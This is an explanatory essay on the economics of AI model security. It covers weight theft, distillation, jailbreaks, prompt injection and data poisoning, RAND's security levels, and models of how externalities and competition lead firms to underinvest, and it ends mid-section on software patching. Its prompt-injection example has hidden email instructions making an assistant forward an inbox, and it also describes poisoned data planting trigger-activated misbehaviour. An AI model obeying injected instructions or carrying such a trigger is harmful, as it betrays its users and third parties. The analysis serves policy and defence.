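# When competitive markets underinvest in AI model security, and what changed that for software

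## What AI model security protects and who loses when it fails

AI model security means protecting AI models, mostly the large ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, against theft, copying, tampering and deliberate misuse. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI largely decide for themselves how much to spend on it. When security fails, the developer, its customers and people who never bought anything from it can each bear part of the loss. A company that bears only part of a loss has reason to underinvest, which means spending less on security than would minimise the total cost to everyone affected. Economists have studied this problem in computer security since about 2000. Software makers faced it before AI developers did, and some of them began to take security more seriously from 2002 on.

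Security in this sense deals with adversaries, people who work to cause a failure. It is distinct from accidents, such as a chatbot giving a wrong drug dose because its training data contained errors, and from misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend. Unlike accidents, adversaries adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company released a new model while the Chinese firm MiniMax was copying an older one, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

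AI model security overlaps with other AI risks. A misaligned model with access to its developer's computers would pose much the same problem as a disloyal employee, and some of the same controls would help against both. Sabotaged training data can produce errors that look like accidents. But the economic analysis that follows concerns deliberate attacks.

### Five kinds of failure

The most complete failure is theft of the model weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief who has them can run the model without its developer and with no restrictions or monitoring. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are an attractive target because producing them takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and research, while using them takes very little. It cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly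 $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which these models handle text. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, and RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024.

Preventing model theft is mainly the developer's job, and it is hard. RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and warned that heavy spending against one category does not close a gap in another. Developers have a commercial motive to prevent theft, because a thief takes what they paid to create. The public has a separate interest, because a stolen model might help someone do serious harm. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no theft to prevent, but the model can still be misused.

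A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability without touching its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but unauthorised distillation uses somebody else's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, repeated the charge in their joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026) and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

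A developer cannot fully protect its model alone, because copying traffic also arrives through cloud platforms and resellers, and copiers spread their requests so that no single company can spot the whole campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want all of these companies to pool what they see. When protection fails, the developer loses because a competitor gains in months what would otherwise take far more time and money. Anthropic argues that outsiders lose as well, since a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help. That is plausible, but it is a forecast by the injured party, and the company's post includes no tests of the copied models. The copiers' own customers may also lose. Caixin reports that Anthropic later alleged that Chinese developers passed their users' data to Claude during distillation.

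A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It requires only access to the model. Anthropic lists bioweapons development and malicious cyber activity among the harms its safeguards are meant to stop. If a jailbroken model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network, the hospital suffers the loss, though it may have had no dealings with the developer. The criminal is the developer's customer and got what he wanted, so he won't press the developer for better protection.

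The victim of prompt injection is the customer. Someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and those instructions make it act against its user. For example, an assistant that sorts email might open a message containing an invisible instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The developer can train the model to disregard such instructions, and the business that built the assistant can limit what the model may do without a person's approval. Neither party fully controls the other's measure, and the people who wrote the emails have no say in either.

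Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data before the model exists. Developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so they have less control over it than over the weights. Planted material could teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model trained on poisoned data could leak the developer's research secrets when triggered, which would make the developer the main victim. More often, the customers who rely on the model would probably suffer first.

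| Failure | Who can prevent it | Developer's loss | Paying customer's loss | Third parties' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Developer and its suppliers | Exclusive use of what it paid to train | Little directly | Harm done with a copy that nobody monitors |
| Unauthorised distillation | Developer, cloud platforms, resellers | Sales, and its lead over rivals | Little directly | Harm done with copies that may lack safeguards |
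| Jailbreak | Developer | Mainly reputation | Usually none; the customer may be the attacker | Most of the loss |
| Prompt injection | Developer, and the business that builds the product | Reputation and lost custom | Most of the loss: leaked data, unwanted actions | Exposure of people whose data the customer holds |
| Tampered training data | Developer and its data suppliers | Retraining, possibly leaked secrets | Unreliable or hostile outputs | Harm to people whom those outputs affect |

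These entries follow from how each attack works. They show who bears the losses, but not how large the losses are. Losses to third parties could range from nothing to catastrophic.

### The RAND security levels

The five security levels that RAND proposed, SL1 to SL5, are a common measure of how well a developer protects its weights from theft. RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The people, time and money behind each class of attacker are listed below, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

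| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far smaller means but real access |
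| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker budget that RAND's security levels are meant to withstand grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2, a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3, tenfold again to SL4 and a hundredfold again to SL5. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a developer at that level. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, and from SL4 upwards the measures noticeably reduce productivity and convenience.

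Experts disagree widely about how well the upper levels would work. The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and SL5 remains a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version drawn up with AI laboratories and government partners, concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to arrange, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

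RAND's scale covers only part of AI model security. RAND included distillation among its methods of attack, as a way to mimic a model's weights, but left out training data poisoning, most prompt injection, and misuse through ordinary access to a model. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### Externalities and the origin of security economics

The third-party losses in the first table are externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction, as when a factory's smoke dirties the washing of people who buy nothing from it. The standard example in computer security dates from early 2000, when attackers took over many poorly protected machines and used them to flood Yahoo and other big websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Many of the machines belonged to universities. The economist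 Hal Varian observed in *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000), a *New York Times* column, that the universities found the takeover a nuisance but did not bear most of the cost.

The familiar version of the example comes from Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, credited Varian with the point. In his version, a user might happily spend $100 on software that protects his own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey, and a later retelling uses $20 instead of $100. Suppose the $1 program would prevent $5 of damage to other people. If the user bought it, everyone taken together would be $4 better off, but he would be $1 worse off, so he doesn't buy it.

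Anderson compared this to a village common where a hundred peasants graze sheep. Whoever adds a sheep gets nearly the whole benefit, while the other ninety-nine each suffer slightly thinner pasture, so the peasants keep adding sheep until the grass is gone. He concluded that the solution was regulation, not technology. Varian proposed making network operators liable for such attacks, because they know how to prevent them. Making ordinary computer owners pay would achieve little, since most have no idea how to do so.

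Anderson concluded from this and other cases that a system is likely to be poorly protected when the party able to protect it is not the one that suffers when it fails. His other examples included medical payment systems that insurers pay for, which neglect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurer's wish for information. Poor protection need not mean a small budget. In Anderson's study of cash-machine fraud, banks that could push losses onto customers spent more on security than banks that could not, but they spent the money badly.

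With AI models, the principle covers both harm to customers and harm to strangers. A paying customer who suffers from prompt injection can complain, negotiate a contract or switch developers, provided he can tell a secure product from an insecure one. The hospital in the jailbreak example has no such leverage because it isn't a customer. Developers also have more at stake than the owner of a hijacked computer, who loses almost nothing when his machine attacks Yahoo, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen loses a great deal. We would therefore expect developers to need the least outside pressure to prevent distillation, which threatens their own sales, and the most to prevent jailbreaks, where nearly all the direct harm falls on strangers. Concern for reputation may narrow that gap, but it is hard to say from first principles by how much.

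In December 2000 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington had already brought together forty experts to consider whether market forces would provide enough security or whether government had to step in. Anderson's paper brought the vocabulary of microeconomics to such questions, and a research field quickly grew up around them. In October 2006 *The Economics of Information Security*, a review by Anderson and Moore in the journal *Science*, described a "thriving and fast-moving discipline" with work on software flaws, insurance against attacks, privacy and the design of file-sharing networks. The discipline still started from the idea that systems tend to fail when "the person guarding them is not the person who suffers".

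Policy researchers have since applied the same reasoning to AI. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators set up these schemes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Their belief is weaker evidence than a measured shortfall would be. Mitch and colleagues say competitive pressure raises doubts about whether AI developers' voluntary commitments are adequate. They also warn that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms and slow innovation.

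## How much security is enough

A developer spends enough on security when it minimises the cost of protection plus everyone's remaining expected losses. Spending less is underinvestment, and spending more is overinvestment. Perfect security is the wrong standard because protection can cost more than the losses it prevents. A developer that spends $10 million to prevent $1 million of expected losses makes its system safer but leaves everyone together $9 million poorer.

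A breach does not prove underinvestment, because a firm that spends exactly the right amount still accepts some chance of one. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) cited a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected breaches within a year, with average losses above $2 million among those who gave figures. They inferred that many firms were apparently not investing enough, but these figures don't establish that. Under their own model, which became the standard one in the field, a firm underinvests only if some further measure would cost less than the losses it could be expected to prevent.

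### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes a single firm with something to protect. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further protection. L is the loss from a breach, already scaled down by the chance that nobody attacks: if a breach would cost $200 million and the chance of an attack is one half, L is $100 million. The expected loss without further spending is then v times L. If the firm spends an amount z on security, the breach probability falls from v to S(z,v), and the firm's total expected cost is

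z + S(z,v)L.

The firm chooses the z that makes this sum smallest. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite amount of spending brings it to zero. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected losses by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar would save less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

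How fast S falls is an assumption, and Gordon and Loeb tried two families of curves: S = v/(αz+1)^β and S = v^(αz+1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, and it is usually much lower. In the second family, very vulnerable things can be so expensive to protect that the firm should not try. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, it should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. An AI developer might reason the same way if it were convinced that a leading state could take its weights whatever it did.

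*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that the 37% limit holds whenever no dollar of security spending cuts the breach probability by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. This is roughly true of independent layers of protection if an attacker has to get through all of them and the firm buys the most cost-effective ones first. In the proof, u is the optimal spending divided by the expected loss that remains after it. The optimal spending is then at most u·e^(−u) times the original expected loss, and u·e^(−u) peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when u is 1.

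The 37% limit does not hold for every curve. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, constructs one on which enough spending removes the risk entirely. The best spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if a minor smoothness condition is dropped. In the extreme case, the last dollar removes nearly as much risk as the first, so if any spending is worthwhile, it is worth spending enough to remove all the risk. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original families of curves described any real system. A developer that cites 37% as a general ceiling on security budgets is therefore overstating the result.

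### Adding other people's losses

The original model left out externalities. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, added them by separating the firm's private loss from the social loss, which also includes the losses a breach causes everyone else. The firm still minimises z + S(z,v)L, where L is its private loss. The socially optimal spending minimises the same expression, but with the social loss as L. Where the 37% limit holds, it applies to the expected social loss, so the socially optimal spending can exceed the firm's entire expected loss.

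*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) uses the curve S = v/(z+1) as an illustration. With z and L in millions of dollars, the best spending is z = √(vL) − 1. Suppose that v = 0.2 and that a breach would cost the firm $100 million and everyone together, including the firm, $1 billion. The firm considers only its own loss, so it spends √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million. The best spending for everyone is √200 − 1, or about $13.1 million.

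| | Firm counts its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $3.5m | $13.1m |
| Probability of a breach | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Firm's spending plus its own expected loss | $7.9m | $14.6m |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $40.2m | $12.7m |
| Total social cost | $48m | $27m |

The firm underinvests by $9.7 million. At its chosen level, another dollar of security would save the firm just under a dollar, and save the firm and outsiders together nearly ten. Spending the extra $9.7 million would make the firm $6.6 million worse off and outsiders $27.5 million better off. Even among firms that spent the right amount, about one in seventy would suffer a breach.

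The size of the gap depends heavily on the curve. With the second Gordon-Loeb family and α = 1, the same losses justify spending $2.2 million if only the firm's losses count and $3.6 million if everyone's do, a shortfall of only $1.4 million. We can therefore be fairly confident that the firm spends too little in cases like this one, but much less confident about the size of the shortfall.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave like the one in the example. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no consideration to externalities when deciding how much to spend on security. Four companies that the researchers studied in depth, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, sharply raised their spending right after a major breach. This is consistent with underinvestment, but also with firms misjudging their vulnerability and learning from the breach. None of these companies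 was an AI developer.

### Where AI strains the model

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not react to what the firm does. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who sees how well the firm is protected and then decides how many attempts to make, each at a cost. The attacker gives up once an attempt is so unlikely to succeed that the prize no longer justifies its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the amount the firm must spend to reach that point the "Price of Deterrence". Depending on the values assumed, the firm does best to spend that full amount, a smaller amount, or nothing.

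In one of their numerical cases, with the figures read here as millions of dollars, the defender stands to lose $10 million and the attacker stands to gain the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million, and a single attempt would succeed 75% of the time. Deterrence costs $6.9 million, and the defender should pay it. If the attacker tries only once, the Gordon-Loeb formula gives an optimal spending of $1.7 million for the same figures.

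If the stolen model is worth $100 million to the attacker, the cost of deterrence rises to about $74 million, and a developer with $10 million to lose does best by spending nothing. But if the theft would cost society as a whole $100 million, the $74 million is worth spending. A determined attacker can therefore turn moderate underinvestment into no investment at all. The calculation is even less certain when the attacker is a state agency, since state agencies don't need to make a profit and nobody knows what a rival's model is worth to them.

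The losses are also hard to estimate. Gordon and colleagues found that every kind of firm they surveyed had trouble putting a dollar value on future breaches, and those firms at least had past breaches to learn from. In the worked example, a social loss of $100 billion instead of $1 billion would raise the best spending from $13 million to $140 million, so a hundredfold error in the loss becomes roughly an elevenfold error in the budget. That is still too large for the calculation to settle what a developer should spend. Unlikely disasters matter a great deal, because a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss adds as much to the expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion.

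Gordon and Loeb expressly excluded catastrophes. Their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Few people would accept that equivalence if the loss were a pandemic. A society that dislikes large risks should spend more than the formula suggests, so for the worst misuse of AI models, the formula's result is better read as a minimum. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, which gives it a reason to spend less.

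Some security measures also work only as a complete package. The formula assumes that every dollar helps a little, but RAND warned that heavy spending against one kind of attack leaves gaps elsewhere. Suppose a complete package would cut the breach probability from 20% to 1%, while half of it would achieve almost nothing. With the losses from the worked example, the package is worth $19 million to the firm and $190 million to everyone. If it costs $30 million, the firm buys none of it, even though the full package is worth buying. If it costs $15 million, the firm buys it to avoid its own losses and does not underinvest, even though outsiders bear nine tenths of the loss. An externality creates a shortfall only if the firm's own losses don't already justify every worthwhile measure.

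### Several developers with equally dangerous models

The analysis so far has considered each developer's security separately, but when several developers hold equally dangerous models, the public's safety depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a walled city to distinguish three cases. In the total effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all the builders. In the weakest link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

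When security depends on total effort, parties free ride. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the total is too low because that party ignores the benefit to the rest. Adding parties raises the best total but leaves the actual total unchanged. Developers who pool warning signs of distillation campaigns are roughly in this position, since each benefits from what the others report. Varian gets the same result for best shot, where security depends on the greatest single effort. An AI example would be a defence against prompt injection that one developer discovers and all can copy, so each has reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

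Theft of model weights most closely resembles the weakest-link case in Varian's model, where security depends on the party that makes the least effort. A criminal group that wants a model for cyberattacks needs only one copy, so if five companies hold models that would serve equally well, it can pick the easiest target. In Varian's model, no party gains from exceeding the lowest level of effort, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Identical parties can still reach the best level, however many there are, but if their costs differ, the system becomes less reliable as more of them join.

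The good result for identical parties does not carry over to AI, because Varian counts only benefits to the parties themselves. Developers could match each other's security perfectly and all still spend too little to protect a hospital that deals with none of them. Matching can also keep security low, because no developer has a reason to improve first if it expects the others to stay at a low level. Varian thinks the best of the possible outcomes is the most likely, since all parties prefer it, but that seems optimistic for companies that can't observe one another's security.

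Real developers also have secrets to protect, so the leaders' security won't be as weak as that of the most careless. But their extra spending does less for the public than it appears to. Suppose that ten developers each face an independent 1.4% chance of theft, the best level in the worked example. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 13%. If one of the ten stays at 20% instead, that chance rises to about 30%. The careless developer then contributes more risk than the other nine combined, so money for security would do the most good there.

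If anyone can download an open-weight model, guarding the weights of other models that are equally dangerous no longer keeps the capability from anyone who wants it. But while one developer's model can do harm that no other can, the public depends on that developer's security alone, and protecting the weights delays the spread of that capability until others catch up.

### When firms spend too much

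*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds to Varian's list the case where an attacker strikes only the least protected target. A developer can then avoid attack by being slightly better protected than another developer. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) works out the consequences for households. A burglar can see iron bars on a window, so they may send him next door, and if he breaks in anyway, he has less time to steal. He can't see a safe until he is inside, so it only limits what he takes. Households choosing either precaution don't consider its general deterrent effect. If everyone had a safe, for example, burglary would pay less and there would be less of it.

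Households acting alone buy fewer hidden precautions than they would if they decided together. They may buy too many visible precautions if these mainly divert burglars to other houses, or too few if these mainly deter burglary altogether. Similarly, if two AI developers each spend $5 million to look like the harder target, and a thief still succeeds against one of them as often as before, the $10 million is wasted.

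Shavell counts only the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort as a loss to society, because the stolen goods move from one person to another. By that standard, even victims who act together spend too much on precautions. The same reasoning would imply that a developer's lost sales from unauthorised distillation overstate the social loss, since the copier and its customers gain a cheaper model. That argument has some force, but a copy without safeguards can injure third parties, which stolen goods rarely do. Shavell also acknowledges that theft can distort the effort people put into their work, and a company that expects rivals to copy its next model may train a less ambitious one.

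Users can overinvest in security even when attackers strike at random. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, describe a network with one computer at the centre and four around it, in which an infection can spread along the connections. In one stable outcome, the four outer users protect themselves completely and the central one hardly at all. Protecting the centre and leaving the others nearly open would raise expected infections from 0.16 to 0.64, but would reduce the total cost of security and infections, with each infection counted as 1, from about 1.44 to 1.04. AI developers' customers could overinvest in the same way if a shared supplier neglects its security and each customer buys elaborate protection against the resulting risk.

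Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that networks do not always underinvest in security. They can prove underinvestment only under certain conditions, such as when all members occupy similar positions and behave alike. Attackers who choose their targets give members another reason to overinvest, because each member's protection diverts the attack elsewhere. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) finds this kind of overinvestment in large rings, where each member has only two neighbours.

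Security that diverts thieves to other targets can still benefit society. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that the people a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions, which shifts the crime to people it hurts less. Society would likewise gain if thieves gave up on the most dangerous model and stole a weaker one. But developers protect what is valuable to them, and the most profitable model may not be the most dangerous.

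Cooperation can deter copying instead of diverting it to other developers. If one developer blocks a copier's accounts, the copier can move to another developer with an equally good model, so the blocking protects the first developer at the second's expense. If developers and cloud platforms share what they see, as the American security agencies want, the copier has no easier target. Shavell's equivalent is a condominium association that puts bars on everybody's windows.

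## How competition changes spending on security

The Gordon-Loeb model considers a firm with no competitors, but AI developers have rivals, and competition could raise or lower their security spending. A developer might spend more to win customers from a rival, or spend less because better protection would mostly start a price war. The effect depends on how the firms earn money and on whether the people hurt by a breach are the ones who choose the product.

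### Firms that charge a price

*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) describes two firms with similar products. Each buyer prefers one product, and τ measures how much buyers mind using the other. When τ is small, the products are close substitutes and competition is intense. The firms first choose their level of security, then their prices. Buyers then pick a product, and hackers decide whether to attack.

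A firm's security, σ, is the share of attacks it stops. It costs kσ²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A hacker who gets in gains h for every customer the firm has. If the firm serves a share n of the market, a hacker can expect to gain h(1−σ)n from an attack, and attacks if that exceeds the cost of trying. Hackers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number who attack is also h(1−σ)n. A fraction 1−σ of them succeed, so there are h(1−σ)²n successful attacks. The 1−σ is squared because security deters some hackers and stops some of those who still attack.

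The firm's profit is

π = [r − h(1−σ)²Δ]n − kσ²/2,

where r is its revenue per customer and Δ is the damage it suffers from each successful attack. Every extra customer makes the firm a more attractive target and adds h(1−σ)²Δ to its expected losses, much like a production cost. Each successful attack also costs every customer of the firm an amount L. A share μ of buyers are informed, meaning that they can see how secure each product is and take it into account. The rest ignore the risk, though they suffer from breaches all the same.

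Informed buyers find a product less attractive as it grows, because popular products draw hackers. This weakens price competition, since a firm that cuts its price gains customers but also attracts more attacks, which puts some informed buyers off. With better security, growth no longer deters those buyers, so price cuts win more business. Better security also lowers the expected cost of serving each extra customer, giving firms another reason to cut prices. Both firms end up charging less, so a firm that foresees this invests less in security.

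When the two firms compete on price, each chooses

σ = h(4Δ − μL) / [6k + h(4Δ − μL)],

while the best level for firms and customers together is

σ = h(2Δ + L) / [2k + h(2Δ + L)].

The firms always stop a smaller share of attacks than would be best. With h, k, Δ and L all set to 1 and half the buyers informed, they stop 37% of attacks when they should stop 60%, and they suffer about two and a half times as many successful attacks as they should. Part of the shortfall is an externality, since the firms don't bear their customers' losses. But even with L set to zero, the firms stop only 40% of attacks when 50% would be best. They spend too little even on protecting themselves, because competition passes some of the savings on to customers as lower prices.

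Here, informed buyers lead firms to provide less security and charge more. In the same example, the firms stop 40% of attacks if no buyer is informed and only 33% if all are. With τ at 1, the price rises from 1.36 to 1.89. The more buyers care about security, the more a firm's improvement intensifies price competition, so the firm has more reason not to improve. Uninformed buyers then pay more for a less secure product. De Cornière and Taylor show that the opposite holds for ordinary quality, which firms invest in more when more buyers notice it.

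This result depends on the two firms competing for a fixed number of buyers. If better security also brings in people who would otherwise buy neither product, a larger share of informed buyers can raise security, although in the paper's numerical example it stays below the best level. A monopolist whose product is valuable enough to sell to everyone chooses the best level, because it can raise its price by what the extra security is worth to buyers. Adding a second firm makes security worse, but adding a third can improve it again, since each firm's choice then has less influence on its rivals' prices.

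If the products are nearly identical, one of the two firms may invest more in security, charge less and win most of the market. It then suffers more breaches than its less secure rival, because its size attracts more hackers. Breach counts are therefore a poor way to tell which firm invests more in security.

De Cornière and Taylor present the price effect as one of several forces affecting security. It is a theoretical result that depends on firms anticipating how their security spending will affect rivals' prices. The externality does not depend on such foresight, so it is the safer reason to expect underinvestment.

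### Firms that live on advertising

When advertisers pay instead of users, r in the profit function becomes a fixed amount R per user. Firms have no price to protect, so they lose that reason to limit spending on security. They invest in security to take informed users from a rival, and they invest more when users are better informed, when each user brings in more revenue, and when the products are closer substitutes.

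Competing firms can even invest too much in security. When a user switches, one firm gains R and the other loses R, so the switch is worth far more to the winning firm than to society. With the same values as before and τ = 1, the firms overinvest if μ(R − 0.32) > 1. If half the users are informed, this happens when a user is worth more than 2.32 times the damage that one successful attack does to the firm. If only one user in ten is informed, the threshold rises to 10.32 times. Free consumer services tend to have few informed users, so de Cornière and Taylor expect overinvestment only where the products hardly differ.

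Competition clearly helps when the alternative is a monopolist funded by advertising. Such a monopolist invests less in security than either of two competing firms of the same size, because it cannot charge users for security and has no rival to lose them to.

### What fines and compensation would do

De Cornière and Taylor also ask how a regulator could correct these choices with a fine f for each successful attack and compensation g for each customer. Each firm serves half the market, so its customers together lose L/2 in an attack. For firms that compete on price, the right fine is

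f = ¼[2Δ + (3 + μ)L − μg].

In the running example, the required fine is 1.375 if customers get no compensation, although they lose only 0.5 in total. A fine equal to their loss would make the firm take that loss into account, but the firm would still hold back on security spending to keep prices up, so the fine has to be larger. Full compensation lowers the required fine slightly, to 1.25, because customers who expect to be repaid worry less about how attractive a target the firm is.

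For firms funded by advertising, a fine of L/2 combined with full compensation for customers produces the best level of security. The fine should never be higher than that. A fine alone may not work, because where firms overinvest and customers get no compensation, the regulator would have to pay firms for being breached to bring their spending down. Compensation corrects overinvestment because users who will be repaid no longer switch to the more secure product.

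Customers can also protect themselves, for instance by encrypting what they store with the firm. A fine makes the firm invest more in security, and its customers respond by taking fewer precautions. When most customers are sophisticated, de Cornière and Taylor find a case in which introducing a small fine increases the total damage from breaches.

### One AI provider and its competing customers

Many people use AI models through a product that another company has built. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain with one provider that sells access to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it occasionally gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which hurts the agency's reputation.

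Tsoy's model covers safety broadly, including bad advice, toxic language and help with misconduct, and it has no attacker who adapts. Among security problems, it applies best to prompt injection, where both the provider and the business that builds the product can reduce the risk.

The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. Each firm adds as much safety work of its own as it wants, and the firms compete by deciding how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

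c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety investment and k is the firm's own. The fraction is the cost of accidents, which falls as either party invests more, but by less each time. The number b measures how expensive accidents are and β how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the provider's general work is useful for the firm's particular product.

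Each firm has a target level of safety, (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), and makes up any shortfall left by the provider's work. Here λ is the cost of the firm's safety work, and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its own costs rise. Competition makes A large relative to the effect on the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from that shift. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profits of the firms and the provider.

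Suppose there are five firms, β is 1, and their products are moderately similar, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each firm then aims for about 53% more safety than would maximise industry profit. That target is still about 3% too low for society, once buyers' gains from cheaper products count as well. If the products are more alike, at 0.8, the target is about 9% too high.

More competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, because they also reduce each firm's sales and profits, and therefore how much it gains from lower costs. With similarity at 0.5, each firm's target falls by a third as the number of firms rises from two to ten. The provider's incentive, however, grows with the number of firms, because a single improvement helps all of them. With enough firms, the provider may invest so much that the firms add nothing themselves.

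The provider loses nothing directly when a chatbot misbehaves. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model, and in bargaining it gets only part of what the improvement is worth to them. With the same five firms, equal bargaining power on both sides and ρ at 0.5, the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for everyone in the chain if the firms pay a fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the model. It invests about 18% if they pay a marked-up price per token. The markup makes every sale more expensive for the firm, so each dollar the provider collects costs the firm about $1.17, which leaves less to share.

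In these two cases the firms make up for the provider's shortfall themselves, so the final products are as safe as they would otherwise be, but the work costs more because each firm repeats it. The shortfall is more serious when firms add no protections of their own, because the provider's decision then determines how safe every product is. The firms might be willing to pay for a safer model together, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay.

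Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm and considers only frequent, smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces. The basic welfare measure counts profits and what buyers gain from the products, but not the harm accidents do to buyers. An extension includes that harm, which usually justifies more investment. It doesn't always, because a safer model makes production cheaper, which raises sales, and higher sales can mean more accidents.

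The basic version also has only one provider. Tsoy argues that several competing providers would change the fees but not the investments. That conclusion depends heavily on the order of events in the extension. Firms pair up with providers before the providers choose their safety levels, so no provider can win a customer by being safer. That kind of competition for customers drives investment among de Cornière and Taylor's advertising firms.

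In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak rule can leave safety lower than no rule. Tsoy says their model has one provider and one firm, uses a simpler formula for the cost of safety, and doesn't directly include competition or bargaining, and attributes the different results to these choices. Regulators can't yet know which assumptions are closer to the truth, so they can't rule out that a weak rule would make things worse.

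In Tsoy's model, if the law moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability raises investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents that liability covers. Otherwise the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, which reduces safety investment too.

### How rivalry affected software patches

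Evidence from AI markets is lacking, but economists have measured how competition affects the time software makers take to release patches (updates that close security flaws), with conflicting results.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several vendors, using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Vendors released patches faster when more companies shared the flaw, whether those companies were direct rivals or in other markets.

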